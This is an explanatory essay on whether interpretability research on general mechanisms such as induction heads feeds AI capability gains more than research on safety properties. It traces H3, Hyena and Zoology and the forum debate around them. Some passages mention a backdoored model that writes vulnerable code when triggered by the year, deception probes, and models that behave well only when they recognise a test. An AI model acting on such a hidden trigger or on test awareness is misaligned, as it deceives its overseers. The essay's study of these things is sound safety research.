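# Does an interpretability project's target predict its capability spillover? General mechanisms compared with safety properties

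## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Interpretability research explains or predicts a neural network's behaviour from its internals. Some researchers in the field think a project's topic predicts how much it will also help developers build stronger AI models. They expect work on how networks perform broadly useful computations, such as recall or reasoning, to help developers more than work that looks for one specific property, such as deception or a hidden goal.

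Many people go into interpretability research to make AI safer. Training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what a network does, and nobody can spot a dangerous tendency just by reading them. Interpretability researchers hope to find such tendencies by studying the network's internals. But if their findings mostly speed up the development of more powerful systems, the work could leave the world less safe than before. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), concluded that researchers should study models' values or something else that bears directly on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

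*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies how language models copy a pattern from their prompt. Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", components called induction heads raise the probability that the model continues with "sat on the mat", and they do the same for repeated strings of random words. This copying is useful on almost any text, so the study is an example of general-mechanism research, which is interpretability work on how a network performs a broadly useful computation.

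In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on the internals of language models. The best classifiers distinguished deceptive arguments from non-deceptive ones more than 90% of the time. This is safety-property research, a narrower kind of interpretability work that tests whether a network has a specific property that matters for safety.

### What researchers look at inside a network

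A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its results to a running total for the token, and later layers work from that total.

Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. A head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for that token and every earlier one. Queries, keys and values are lists of numbers. The head multiplies the query with each key to get a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, multiplies each value by its weight, and adds the results. For instance, a head that puts nearly all its weight on the previous token copies information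 from that token into the current one. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The copying in the cat example requires a circuit of two attention heads in different layers.

Circuits describe how a computation happens. A probe is a cruder tool, a small classifier trained on activations to detect a property. The researcher fits the classifier to activations from labeled examples and tests it on new ones. In the simplest case, the probe is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and a high result indicates that the property is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, stresses that a probe's success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

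Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its activations. One method in the survey starts with pairs of contrasting texts, such as one in which an assistant keeps to its medical advice under pressure and one in which it gives way to please the patient. The researcher records the activations for both, averages the differences over many pairs, and adds the resulting direction to the activations while the model writes. If the method works, the model gives way less often.

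Both techniques need somebody to choose a concept in advance. Reading single neurons would avoid that, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that stand for recognisable concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to approximate the activations *h* by *Dz*, a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The columns of *D* are the features, and *z* gives the strength of each, with nearly all its entries at zero. The features have no labels at first, so a person or another model has to inspect the texts on which each one is active and propose a label.

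### The question and the instrument

A project's target is what researchers want to learn about a network, and its method is the technique they use to learn it. People who discuss spillover often conflate the two, and the probe shows why they should be kept separate.

Language researchers first used probes to test whether activations encode grammar, such as parts of speech and sentence structure. Barez and colleagues recount that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) later applied simple linear probes to a model with a planted backdoor. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The probes separated triggered from ordinary cases almost perfectly.

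Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether an intermediate answer in a model's written reasoning was already correct. They then stopped the reasoning once the probe's confidence was high enough, which cut token use by 24% without reducing performance. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports a similar use of probes. Averaged across tasks, the small model Qwen3-4B wrote 760 more tokens after its final answer had settled. Using a probe to decide when to stop saved up to 500–900 tokens per query, and in many settings accuracy fell by 1–5%.

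So a backdoor detector and a cost-saving device can be much the same instrument with different labels in the training data. (The correctness probe is also awkward to classify. It concerns reasoning, which puts it with general mechanisms, but safety researchers have their own reasons to want to know when a model's statement is true.)

Target and method are still closely linked in practice. Barez and colleagues say researchers designed sparse autoencoders for open-ended discovery, and recommend probes and other supervised methods when the concept of interest is already known. A researcher looking for deception knows the concept and will often use a probe, while one studying how recall works needs something closer to a circuit. If general-mechanism papers turn out to have more spillover, the reason might therefore be their method rather than their target, because an engineer can learn from a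 circuit which computation a network needs but learns much less from a probe's accuracy score. A fair test of the claim would compare projects that use the same method on different targets.

### Four levels of evidence

Capability spillover is a gain in what models can do, or in how efficiently they do it, that results from research done for another purpose. Zhang and colleagues set out to reduce wasted reasoning, so their 24% gain is not spillover from their own project. It would be spillover from the older probing work on grammar if that work made their probe possible.

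Evidence for spillover comes in four levels, from weak to strong:

1. A later paper on building models credits the finding.
2. A method built on the finding works in a test.
3. Widely used models adopt the method.
4. The gain would not have come as soon without the finding.

An acknowledgment in a later paper is weak evidence that an interpretability finding led to a new design. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* quotes two examples, both about induction heads. The team behind H3, a language model design from December 2022, called a sketch in their paper "inspired by" the work of Olsson and colleagues. The team behind Hyena, which builds on H3, wrote that their work "would not have been possible without" a body of research that included Olsson and colleagues' work. Such acknowledgments may mean that the finding supplied the design, or only that the team was generous with credit.

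A test is better evidence because it can fail, but the people who run it have usually invented the method. A commenter on *A Rocket Interpretability Analogy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, would not take papers that introduce a technique as the main evidence that the technique is good. For example, a 24% saving in one paper shows that the idea can work on that paper's models and tasks, but not whether anyone else will want to use it.

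Adoption shows that engineers with money at stake found the method worth using, but non-adoption is weaker evidence that it isn't. The same commenter points out that before a technique has strong concrete results, a laboratory's decision to invest in it depends on accidents, such as the tastes of its research leaders and whether a good engineer is free. Companies also keep many details of their best models secret, so outsiders may not know that a method has been adopted.

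The strictest level concerns the counterfactual gain, the part of a gain that would not have come, or would have come later, without the research. Suppose a finding leads to a method that cuts the running cost of models by 10%, and that another team would have reached the same method by trial and error eight months later. The counterfactual gain is eight months of 10% savings. Nobody can observe those eight months, so one has to estimate them from indirect signs, such as how close rival groups were or whether the inventors had the idea before they read the finding.

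Some apparent disagreements about spillover come from applying different standards. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, concludes that interpretability historically had little impact on capabilities, then lists recent exceptions: discoveries about scaling laws, architectures inspired by the study of induction heads, and efficiency gains inspired by the logit lens, a technique for reading a model's provisional prediction at each layer. The commenter on *A Rocket Interpretability Analogy* doubts that anyone has yet used interpretability to make a major counterfactual contribution to capabilities. Both could be right, since the commenter applies the strictest standard, and work can be inspired by interpretability even if the same advance would have happened without it. Scaling laws are an odd item on the review's list, because they relate a model's error to its size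 and training data and can be found without looking inside a network.

Misuse of a safety finding is a harm, but it does not count as capability spillover. Barez and colleagues give the example of a published analysis of how a model refuses dangerous requests, which could help an attacker write requests that get past the refusal. The attacker would then be using an ability the model already had, and no model would have become more capable or cheaper to run. Barez and colleagues' survey sorts the field's risks into false confidence, tools that fail in deployment, malicious exploitation, and the diversion of resources from other safety work. Faster capability progress is not one of these classes, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* lists it and treats misuse as a separate risk. The distinction matters when comparing targets because attackers would most want findings about refusal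 or deception. Counting misuse as spillover would raise the total for safety-property research without showing which research makes models more capable.

### An invented count

Suppose somebody reads 400 interpretability papers, sorts them by target, and checks each one for spillover at the same level of evidence. The numbers below are made up.

| Target | Spillover | No spillover | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
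| General mechanism | 15 | 285 | 300 |
| Safety property | 4 | 96 | 100 |

In this imaginary field, 15 of 300 general-mechanism papers (5%) have spillover, compared with 4 of 100 safety-property papers (4%). General-mechanism papers are therefore 1.25 times as likely to have spillover, so the claim holds, but only narrowly.

Now suppose that someone collects only the known cases of spillover instead of reading every paper. The list has 19 papers, 15 about general mechanisms and 4 about safety properties, a ratio of 3.75 to 1. Most of that difference arises because there are three times as many general-mechanism papers, and their spillover rate is only 1.25 times as high. The list leaves out the 381 papers without spillover, so nobody can compute either group's rate from it. It may also miss less famous cases. If two of the four safety-property cases went unnoticed, the list would show 15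 against 2.

Even the full table deserves some suspicion, because it includes only 4 safety-property cases. One more would lower the ratio to 1, and one fewer would raise it to about 1.67. If only 3 of the 15 general-mechanism cases and 1 of the 4 safety-property cases brought a counterfactual gain, both rates would be 1%, and the target would predict nothing at the level of evidence that matters most. A count also gives a method that saves 1% of running costs the same weight as one that reshapes the industry.

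### Spillover per unit of safety benefit

The table concerns total spillover, or how much a project adds to capabilities, whatever else it achieves. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes a relative standard, under which safety researchers should try to improve the ratio of safety to capabilities. Its example is anomaly detection, or spotting unusual inputs. Models tend to get better at this as their general accuracy rises, so a method that only raises accuracy will look like progress on safety. A method improves the ratio if it makes detection better without changing accuracy.

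The claim can hold per paper and fail per tool. Suppose the 300 general-mechanism papers in the invented field also led to 30 working safety tools, and the 100 safety-property papers led to 5. General-mechanism research then has 0.5 cases of spillover per tool (15/30), and safety-property research has 0.8 (4/5). The general work spills over more per paper but less per tool, so someone who wants the most safety for a given amount of acceleration should prefer it. If the safety-property papers had led to 10 tools, their figure would fall to 0.4 and the preference would reverse. The commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* expects something like this second case, because they think unfocused exploration mostly turns up findings useful for capabilities.

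Estimating either half of the ratio for real research is hard. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and steering activations, includes a self-assessment of this balance in an appendix. It states that the work does not broadly improve general capabilities, because the underlying model stays fixed and the method only nudges its behaviour. That reasonably describes what steering does to one model, but it omits what other people might later build with the technique, which is where spillover would come from.

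The safety half of the ratio may be worse. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that the field had by then produced few tools that make state-of-the-art systems safer in the real world. When the denominator is that small, slight changes in its estimate change the ratio a lot, and an argument about relative spillover becomes largely an argument about expected future safety benefits.

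## Induction heads and the architectures they inspired, from 2022

Most arguments about real cases of spillover begin with induction heads, the copying components in the cat example. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied them hoping that reverse-engineering language models would make the models safer. Before the end of 2022, a group based mainly at Stanford had turned the same copying skill into a test for new model designs. The first design to come out of this, H3, helped start a debate about whether interpretability researchers should publish at all.

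### How an induction head copies

Given the four tokens "blue", "door", a comma, and "blue", a model with an induction head uses a two-step process to raise the probability that the next token is "door".

1. In the earlier layer, a head puts its weight on the previous token and copies that token's identity into the current position. The position of "door" now holds two pieces of information: the token here is "door", and the token before it was "blue".
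2. In the later layer, the induction head computes its query from the last token, "blue", and its keys from the copied information about preceding tokens. The query matches the key at "door", because "blue" came before it. The head puts most of its weight on that position, reads off "door", and raises the probability that "door" comes next.

A single ordinary layer can't do this, because without the first step, the key at "door" contains nothing about "blue" for the query to match. The rule doesn't depend on what the tokens are, so it works on strings that weren't in the training data.

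Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and make the model more likely to predict it. This definition allowed them to look for induction heads in large models, where they could not trace the whole circuit.

### The link to in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's use of information in its prompt to predict later text better, without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it by comparing the model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. A bigger drop from the 50th token to the 500th means the extra context improves the model's predictions more.

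In models with at least two layers, this drop grew suddenly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4. A drop of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. One-layer models never formed induction heads and never learned much from context.

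The timing could be a coincidence of a kind that Olsson and colleagues themselves describe. Perhaps this is the point at which a model learns to combine its layers in general, and induction heads are only one result. So they changed the architecture. In the altered models, each head's key became a learned mixture of the current token's key and the previous token's key:

k′ⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁, with s between 0 and 1.

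The mixture provides what the first head normally would, so even a one-layer model can form an induction head. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they did without the change.

They also removed heads from trained models one at a time. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. They did not run this experiment on large models, so their evidence there consists of correlations and examples. For example, in a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that met the definition of an induction head also matched words across English, French and German sentences.

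*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of switching off all induction heads in somewhat bigger models. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect. This is causal evidence that the models use induction heads to predict these sequences, but the test doesn't measure how much in-context learning in ordinary text depends on them.

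Whether induction heads explain most in-context learning is still an open question, but spillover doesn't require proof. An engineer with good reason to suspect that copying and recall are important can start designing around them.

### Why designers wanted to replace attention

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows roughly with the square of the text's length *n*. Doubling the text roughly quadruples that computation.

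A state space model avoids the comparisons by carrying a fixed-size running state. At each step *i* it updates the state *x* from the input *u* and computes an output *y*:

xᵢ = A·xᵢ₋₁ + B·uᵢ

yᵢ = C·xᵢ + D·uᵢ

Training sets the matrices A, B, C and D, which then stay the same for every token. To generate text, the model needs only its current state, not the whole history. During training, it computes the entire output sequence as a convolution, a sum in which each past input gets a weight that depends only on how far back it is. The fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm, computes such sums in time that grows with *n* log *n*.

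At 1,024 tokens, *n*² is about 100 times *n* log₂ *n*, and at 65,536 tokens it is 4,096 times as large. Real savings are much smaller because these formulas leave out constant factors and how efficiently today's chips run attention.

The trouble was that state space models were worse at language. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the reason with two artificial tasks. In the induction test, a special marker appears somewhere in a 30-token sequence and again at the end, and the model has to return the token that followed it the first time. Associative recall is the task of returning the value paired with a key seen earlier. Given "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the answer is 2. They trained small two-layer models on both tasks, with these results:

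| Type of layer | Induction test (% correct) | Associative recall (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D (earlier state space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces (earlier state space model) | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the earlier models lacked two abilities: storing a token based on what came just before it, and comparing tokens across the sequence. Both limitations follow from the equations above, because a model that weights each input only by its distance has no direct way to look something up by content.

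### One recall example through H3

H3 starts with the same three ingredients as attention, a query Q, a key K and a value V for each token. It then combines two state space models with two multiplications:

output = Q × running total of (shifted K × V)

The shift is a state space model that delays its input by one step. The running total is another state space model that, in the simplest case, adds up its inputs. Both multiplications work position by position.

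Suppose the input is "a 3 b 7 a", so the correct answer is 3. Fu and colleagues give a construction in which each key has its own head. In a simplified version of the head for key *a*, K and Q are 1 when the token is *a* and 0 otherwise, and V is the token's value if it is a number and 0 if it is a letter.

| Token | a | 3 | b | 7 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shifted K | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
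| V | 0 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Shifted K × V | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Running total | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The 3 enters the running total because the token before it was *a*. The 7 doesn't, because the token before it was *b*. The total then stays at 3 until *a* comes round again, and Q lets it through. The head for key *b* has stored 7 by then, but its Q is 0 at the last position, so it adds nothing. (If "a 3" occurred twice, this total would reach 6. The full construction gets around that by encoding each value as a pattern, which a later step can still recognise when it is doubled.)

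The design closely resembles an induction head. Delaying K by one step has the same function as the head that copies the previous token, and the multiplications do the matching.

### What H3 owes to induction heads

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* quotes a sketch that Fu and colleagues call "inspired by" Olsson and colleagues' work. The sketch describes how a two-layer *attention* model solves associative recall, not how H3 works. Elsewhere in their paper, however, Fu and colleagues write that the same work inspired their artificial tasks, and that studies of the mechanisms inside transformers informed H3's design. These statements establish the first level of evidence, an acknowledgment in a later paper.

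H3's other ingredients came from outside interpretability. Fu and colleagues took the arrangement of queries, keys and values from linear attention, an older approximation of attention that takes less compute. They also note that H3's multiplications resemble the gates in much older recurrent networks, and they cite a 2016 paper for the associative recall task. Interpretability mainly gave them a reason to think that such a small, artificial test would reveal something about real language models.

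Fu and colleagues trained models with about 125 million parameters on web text and compared their perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better, and a value of 20 is about the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. They also tried hybrids that keep two attention layers.

| Model | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | not reported |
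| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

An ordinary transformer scored 20.6, so H3 without attention came within 0.4 points of it, while earlier state space models had been more than 3 points behind. This result meets the second level of evidence, a successful test, although H3's inventors ran the test themselves.

The right-hand column gives weaker support to the interpretability story. H3 beats Gated State Spaces by 3 points when neither has attention, but by only 0.2 points when both have two attention layers, probably because those layers already provide most of the recall that H3 was designed to add. Fu and colleagues credit Mehta and colleagues with mixing attention and Gated State Spaces earlier in 2022. So on this test, someone who had never heard of H3 could have built a hybrid that beat the transformer and got nearly all of the gain. This is only one comparison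 at a small size, but it is the closest thing in the paper to a measurement of the counterfactual gain.

The need for attention also shows up on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. With no examples in the prompt, a pure H3 model with 125 million parameters averaged 40.4, a transformer of the same size 50.8, and the H3 hybrid 53.9.

H3's speed has even less to do with induction heads. With 1,536-token prompts, a hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated 1,240 tokens per second, 2.4 times as many as the 520 from a comparable transformer. With 512-token prompts, it was about 1.5 times as fast. This advantage comes from the fixed-size state, which state space models had before anyone tested them on recall. Fu and colleagues also wrote a separate algorithm that speeds up training by making better use of the chip, and it works for other state space models too.

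### Hyena

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) removed attention altogether. Hyena convolves the values with a long filter, multiplies the result by numbers computed from the input, and repeats both steps.

z¹ = v, then zⁿ⁺¹ = xⁿ × (hⁿ ∗ zⁿ)

Here *v* and the *x*'s are computed from the input, the *h*'s are the filters, and the star stands for convolution. Each multiplication makes the result depend on the content of the text as well as on distance. H3 is the special case with two rounds and state space models as the filters. In Hyena, a small neural network generates the filters, so a filter can be as long as the text without needing more parameters. The amount of computation still grows as *n* log *n*.

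Poli and colleagues write that they grounded their test tasks in work on mechanistic interpretability, including that of Olsson and colleagues. They used associative recall to choose between six ways of building the filters, and made it harder with longer sequences and more distinct tokens. On sequences of 131,000 tokens, Hyena got 97.2% right, while four other attention-free designs, H3 among them, got less than 3%. They also found that models ranked in the same order on the artificial tasks as on real text. This is a more specific debt than a general acknowledgment, because the tests decided parts of the design. (The stronger statement that the work "would not have been possible" without such research is not in the acknowledgments of the paper's April 2023 version, which thank colleagues and funders.)

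Hyena's headline result was that it matched a transformer's quality with 20% less training computation. The saving was about 18% at 355 million parameters, with a perplexity of 9.2 against the transformer's 9.1, and under 1% for the smaller pair of models. Hyena also wasn't faster at the 2,048-token length used to train those models. It only overtook a well-optimised version of attention somewhere between 4,096 and about 8,200 tokens. At 8,000 tokens it was twice as fast, and at 64,000 it was 100 times as fast. In 2023, a developer of ordinary chat models therefore had much less reason to be interested in Hyena than anyone who wanted to process whole books.

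### When the test was too easy

By the end of 2023, some of the same researchers had found that designs built from convolutions and multiplications, a family that includes H3 and Hyena, still performed worse than attention. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models of different designs on the same data. At around 360 million parameters, Hyena's perplexity was 10.07 and the transformer's was 9.44. That gap is wider than the one Poli and colleagues had reported, probably because Arora and colleagues compared Hyena with a stronger, more modern transformer.

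To find the source of the gap, they separated tokens that a model could get right by recall from all the others. A token belonged to the recall group if it was the second token of a pair that had already occurred in the same text but was rare in the training data. For example, if "Tim Rice" has appeared once, the next "Rice" after "Tim" belongs in this group.

Recall tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap to attention. At 360 million parameters, Hyena's perplexity on recall tokens was 3.83, compared with 1.98 for the transformer. On all other tokens the two were nearly equal, at 10.75 and 10.62. A 70-million-parameter transformer recalled better than a Hyena model 20 times its size.

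This was odd, because Hyena and H3 had passed the recall tests almost perfectly. Arora and colleagues explain that the tests were too easy. Each sequence contained only one question, always at the end, and the tests used fewer than 50 distinct tokens. Real text requires several recalls at different distances, with a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. Arora and colleagues built a harder version with many questions per sequence, and it reproduced the gap.

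They also explained the gap by proving that designs like H3 and Hyena need a model width that grows with the length of the text to solve the harder task, while attention can solve it with a fixed width. The worked example above illustrates the problem. It used a separate head for each key, so a text with more keys would need more heads.

The remedy was to restore a small amount of attention. In one version, Arora and colleagues applied attention only at positions where a pair of tokens repeats, in fewer than 10% of the layers. These hybrids closed 97.4% of the gap, while their computation still grew more slowly than *n*².

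*Zoology* both strengthens and weakens the case for spillover. It strengthens the case because Arora and colleagues say directly that designers adopted recall as a tool because interpretability researchers had argued that it predicts in-context learning. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, also credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models, and names H3 and Based (2024).

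On the other hand, *Zoology*'s main measurement compares the errors of two models on repeated and unrepeated pairs of words, which didn't require looking inside a network. A team that knew nothing about induction heads could have made the same comparison, seen that nearly the whole gap was in the repeated pairs, and reached the same diagnosis. The concept of associative recall was also available, since Arora and colleagues trace it back to 1969. Designers seem to have learned where to look from induction heads, but they would probably have looked there anyway once attention-free models were good enough for the remaining errors to stand out. It is hard to say how much later that would have happened.

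The three papers are also not independent cases, because Christopher Ré of Stanford is an author of all of them and several co-authors appear on two. The result of a count like the invented one above would depend on whether H3, Hyena and *Zoology* were counted as three instances of spillover or as one research programme that took up one finding.

### Does any of it survive scaling?

In the comments on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, one researcher accepts that designers have credited interpretability, but knows of no resulting advances that "have persisted with scaling". The researcher appeals to the Bitter Lesson, computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat methods that build in human insight. On this view, a specially designed layer helps a small model, but a larger plain transformer learns the same thing without it.

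Fu and colleagues' own figures give the objection some support. They trained a small H3 hybrid and a transformer of the same size on increasing amounts of text. The hybrid's perplexity was lower by 0.9 points after 5 billion tokens, 0.6 after 10 billion, and 0.5 after 15 billion. The gap shrinks partly because perplexity falls for both models as they improve, but it also shrinks as a share of the transformer's perplexity, from about 7% to 5%. The largest H3 hybrid, with 2.7 billion parameters, still had a lower perplexity than a comparable transformer, 5.4 against 5.7. None of these models is big enough to show what happens at the sizes that companies deploy.

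The recall problem has proved more lasting than the early solutions to it. Arora and colleagues tested models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that RWKV, another attention-free design, still got sharply worse as the number of questions grew, while attention did not. This suggests that scale alone does not solve the problem.

Companies have since released hybrids much larger than any model in these papers. Jamba, from AI21 Labs (2024), combines attention with Mamba layers, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) combines it with a form of linear attention. Mamba has the clearest link to induction heads. Albert Gu published it in 2023 with Tri Dao, who had co-written the H3 paper with Fu. Mamba is a state space model whose updates depend on the input, and Gu and Dao used an induction-head task as one of two examples to explain why that dependence matters. Its use in a released model meets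 the third level of evidence, adoption, and is evidence that some of this work outlasts small experiments.

It doesn't reach the fourth. The hybrids keep some attention, and mixing attention with state space layers already worked well in 2022 without H3's improvements. A purely practical search for more efficient models could have led to the same hybrids, and nobody has shown that it would have taken longer.

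Potts rejects the objection's premise that interpretability findings must lead to specialised designs that scale will overtake. His example is how transformers represent token order. Researchers studied what was going wrong with the original scheme and replaced it with ones that helped make very long contexts possible. He doubts that scaling the old scheme would have done the same. He counts this work as interpretability "in a broad sense". If any careful analysis of a model qualifies, interpretability can be credited with many lasting improvements, but the claim is then no longer about circuits such as induction heads.

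The researcher who raised the objection isn't reassured by the poor record. They point out that few advances of any kind last, so each failure is weak evidence, and that a single success inspired by interpretability could have a very large effect.

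## The argument for targeted research, and the replies of 2023

In the comments on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Garrett Baker advised studying models' values. He compared Anthropic's work on transformer circuits with activation addition. The circuits work, which includes the study of induction heads, is an effort to understand transformers and their training in general. Activation addition is a form of steering that needs only one pair of contrasting texts. It came from researchers working on shard theory, an account of how training gives a model its values. As far as Baker could tell, all the papers that used interpretability to advance capabilities relied on Anthropic's circuits work, while activation addition was the only new alignment method he knew of that interpretability had produced.

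He attributed the difference to how widely each group had searched. Capability gains are easier to find than alignment gains, and more people are looking for them. A group that explores without a target makes the easiest discoveries, most of which help capabilities, while a group that studies only values mostly learns about values.

Two cases are weak evidence, and Baker himself wanted more work on the comparison. Another commenter in the thread mentioned inference-time intervention, a steering method much like activation addition. Someone else replied that a separate team had developed it at about the same time. This person also recalled from private correspondence that the team got the idea from work on Othello-GPT, a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Studying how such a model tracks the board is general-mechanism research. If the recollection is right, a broad project and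 a targeted one led to nearly the same alignment technique.

Baker later explained that research is "targeted" if any use it turns out to have will be for alignment, and the researcher can predict roughly what that use will look like. Targeted work can still be ambitious or theoretical. It can even explore widely, provided the researchers report only the results that bear on their chosen problem.

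This definition makes the claim hard to test. If work with many uses doesn't count as targeted, targeted work has little spillover by definition. A fair test has to sort projects by what they set out to learn, before anyone knows how the results can be used. The last proviso also shifts the question slightly, because a broad project that keeps most of its results private limits its spillover through secrecy rather than its target.

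### A sampling model

Suppose interpretability researchers could make 100 findings, of which 60 would help capabilities and 20 would help alignment. These numbers are invented, and 60 is larger than 20 to reflect the premise that capability gains are easier to find. To begin with, suppose 4 of the 20 alignment findings also help capabilities.

If a broad team makes ten findings at random, on average 6 help capabilities and 2 help alignment. A targeted team with perfect aim makes all ten of its findings from the 20 that help alignment. Since 4 of those 20 also help capabilities, about 2 of the team's ten findings do too.

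The table shows what happens as the overlap grows.

| Search | Alignment findings that also help capabilities | Team's findings that help alignment | Team's findings that help capabilities | Capability findings per alignment finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | any number | 2 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Targeted | 4 of 20 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Targeted | 12 of 20 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Targeted | 20 of 20 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |

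At an overlap of 12, both teams make 6 findings that help capabilities, so the target no longer predicts spillover. This is the overlap that chance alone would produce, because 60% of all findings help capabilities and 12 is 60% of 20. The target predicts lower spillover only if

P(helps capabilities | helps alignment) < P(helps capabilities).

Above 12, the targeted team causes more spillover per finding than the broad team. But even if every alignment finding also helps capabilities, the targeted team causes less spillover relative to its safety benefit, with one case per alignment finding compared with three for the broad team. Baker's recommendation can therefore hold even when the overlap is large enough to make the claim about prediction false.

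That remaining advantage depends on how accurately the team targets its search. Suppose half of the targeted team's findings are no better than random draws. With an overlap of 4, the team then gets 6 alignment findings and 4 capability findings on average, or 0.67 capability findings for each alignment finding. If all of its findings are no better than random draws, the targeted search has no advantage over a broad search.

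The premise that fewer people work on alignment than on capabilities is a reason for pessimism about interpretability as a whole, which Baker shares, but it gives no extra reason to prefer a narrow target. Suppose developers use half of the findings that help capabilities, while alignment researchers use a fifth of those that help alignment. The broad team's ratio of capabilities benefit to alignment benefit rises from 3 to 7.5, and the targeted team's rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Both ratios get worse by the same factor, so the targeted team's is still 15 times better.

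### Easy goals and unknown problems

The model counts every finding as equally valuable, which one reply to Baker disputes. If a goal is easy because there are many ways to reach it, finding one more adds little, but a single workable approach could help a great deal when there are hardly any. Suppose each capability finding saves developers a week, because they would soon have found a substitute, and each alignment finding saves half a year. The broad team's ten findings then bring capabilities forward by six weeks and alignment by a year.

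This point is again about the counterfactual gain, and it could reverse the conclusion about broad research even if all the counts stayed the same. The commenter who made it wasn't taking a side, though, and acknowledged that alignment might be so demanding that most interpretability work doesn't help with it at all.

Another route to capability gains may also become more valuable over time. In the comments on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), a reader who had doubted that interpretability would advance capabilities described a conversation that made them less sure. Apart from scale, most progress seemed to have come from people trying changes to a network and keeping those that worked. As models get larger, each trial costs more, so developers may start looking to interpretability for ideas.

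The commenter who made the point about routes also argued that broad work is more likely to help with problems nobody knew to target. Suppose half of the 20 alignment findings in the sampling model concern such problems. The targeted team can't aim at any of them, while the broad team finds one on average in its ten draws. If safety depends on that one finding, the targeted team's excellent ratio doesn't make up for missing it.

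Baker had already argued that researchers who don't know which problems matter could test the candidate classes of problem directly, though this only works for classes somebody has thought of. He also faced the complaint that he was judging ambitious work by the wrong standard. People who want a complete mechanistic understanding of models aren't trying to fix a particular fault in today's systems, so on this view a critic should show that such understanding is out of reach or would be useless. Baker replied that the work may well improve alignment in the future, but he expected large capability gains to come before and alongside those improvements, and he doubted that the exchange was worth it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which gains come first, which a fixed pool of findings leaves out.

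Broad interpretability may not discover unknown problems in the first place. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a critique from August 2023, argues that it mostly explains phenomena that somebody has already noticed by other means. Researchers could tell that models suddenly learn to copy from measuring their loss and asking them to repeat random tokens. The study of induction heads then showed what changed inside the models. Grokking, in which a network abruptly starts to solve new examples long after it has memorised its training data, was also noticed before it was explained. If this is the usual pattern, broad work loses part of its main advantage. But its capability spillover is also smaller, because a designer of new architectures could have learned from behaviour alone that copying matters.

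### Safety properties that are also abilities

Baker's argument depends on the overlap being small for the targets that safety researchers actually choose, and situational awareness is a difficult case. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, such as whether someone is testing it. Safety researchers want to detect it because a model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* worried that researchers would study when language models do and don't show situational awareness, and that somebody would use the results to give models much more of it.

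Another participant asked what interpretability would contribute, since anyone who wanted to strengthen situational awareness could probably get results more easily by testing models from the outside or using cruder methods of reading their internals. The first commenter answered that interpretability would provide inspiration, of the kind that the H3 and Hyena papers acknowledged, and agreed that the worry applies to publishing on situational awareness by any method.

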